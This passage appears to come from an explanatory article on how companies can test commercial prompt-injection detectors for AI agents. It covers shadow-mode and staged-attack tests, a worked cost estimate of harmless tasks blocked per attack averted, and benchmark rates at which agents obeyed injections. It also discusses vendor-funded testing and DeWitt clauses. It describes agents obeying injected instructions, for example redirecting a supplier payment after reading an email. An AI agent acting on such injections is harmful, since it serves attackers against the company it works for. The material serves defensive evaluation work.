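| The product has blocked a large number of attacks | Run it in shadow mode | The number of flagged attacks that the agent went on to obey |
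| It covers many types of attack | Plant several new examples of each type that could reach the buyer's agent | A separate detection rate for each type |
| The vendor has a large collection of attacks | Compare the current version with one from six months earlier on newer attacks | A higher detection rate with no more false alarms |
| It is accurate and fast | Use the buyer's own outputs with a fixed threshold, and time the longest emails | Both error rates from the same run, and the slowest responses as well as the average |
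| It would have stopped a well-known attack | Run the version and settings from the day before the attack became public | A block, and few harmless items blocked at the same settings |
| It records everything that an agent does | Stage an attack and give the record to an investigator who wasn't told about it | The investigator finds the email that caused the change |

Customers need the vendor's cooperation for some of these tests, because few can run last year's version of a hosted product. A vendor that has not kept old versions can't support the claim that one of them would have stopped an attack.

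### Harmless tasks stopped per attack averted

Such test results can be combined into one number. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, 100 of which involve an injection. The model follows 1% of injections, and the product catches 80% of injections and wrongly stops 2% of harmless tasks. These assumptions are meant to be plausible for a company that few criminals have singled out.

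attacks averted = 100 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8

harmless tasks stopped = 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

The company loses about 25,000 harmless tasks for every attack averted. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Harmless tasks stopped per attack averted |
|---|---|
| None | 25,000 |
| Model obeys 0.1% of injections | 250,000 |
| Model obeys 4% | 6,200 |
| Product catches 99% | 20,200 |
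| Product catches 40% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 injections per million tasks | 250 |
| Product stops 0.1% of harmless tasks | 1,250 |

The range for the model comes from published tests. Single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the weakest agent that Chen and colleagues tested followed 4.00% of unrevised injections from real web pages. The 2% rate for stopped tasks is within the range that Liu measured, but some detectors did far worse. With PIGuard's rates on AgentDojo at its default threshold, the company would lose about 818,000 tasks for each attack prevented.

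Raising the detection rate from 80% to 99%, the improvement that vendors advertise most, reduces the number of harmless tasks stopped per attack averted by only about a fifth. Cutting the share of harmless tasks stopped from 2% to 0.1% reduces that number twentyfold. Choosing where to install the product can achieve the same reduction. If all 100 injections arrive in the 50,000 tasks that involve email from outside the company, screening only those tasks stops about 1,000 harmless ones and still averts 0.8 attacks, which is 1,250 harmless tasks stopped per attack averted.

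The calculation probably overstates the product's value, because the detector and the model may fail on the same attacks. If the product caught only 40% of the injections that would have worked, the cost would double.

The product looks much better against a determined attacker. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, attacks succeeded 56.87% of the time without probes and 12.80% with them. At those rates, the probes would prevent about 44 successful attacks out of 100 injections. If they also stopped 2% of harmless tasks, which is again an assumption, the company would lose about 450 harmless tasks for each attack prevented.

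Whether 25,000 stopped tasks is too many depends on what each one costs. If each takes two dollars of a worker's time, the company pays $50,000 to avert one attack, plus the price of the product. A redirected supplier payment could easily cost more than that, but a nonsensical summary would not. A company could therefore justify the product for agents that move money but not for those that sort newsletters.

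### Who has tested commercial products

Few buyers will run all of these tests themselves, so independent tests matter. Some academic papers name the commercial products they tested. Waibl and colleagues included Lakera Guard in their comparison, and Nasr and colleagues attacked Google's Model Armor. Nasr's team included employees of Google and two of its competitors, and the results were bad for Google's product, which makes them more credible. Each result covers only one version of the product with particular settings.

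Gray Swan's benchmark is closer to a standing public test, though it covers models and not security products. Gray Swan sells testing tools and works with the developers whose models it ranks, so it is not fully independent of them. It has publicly corrected an error in which it labelled some earlier Claude results "without thinking" when the models had been reasoning before they answered, and Anthropic published corrected figures.

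Anyone reading a test report should find out who paid for it, who chose the attacks, whether the vendor saw them in advance, and whether the vendor could have kept the result private. A vendor that can withhold results can make its product look better than it is. Suppose a detector's true catch rate is 80%, and its vendor commissions five tests with 50 different attacks in each. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the five will typically be about 87%. If the vendor publishes only that one, every number in it will be accurate, but readers will overestimate how many attacks the detector catches.

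Contracts can also keep bad results private, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission. People call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose unflattering tests of Oracle's software in the early 1980s led the company to adopt one. A buyer should look for such a clause before the trial starts and ask for the right to share results at least with other customers, so that they can use the evidence too.
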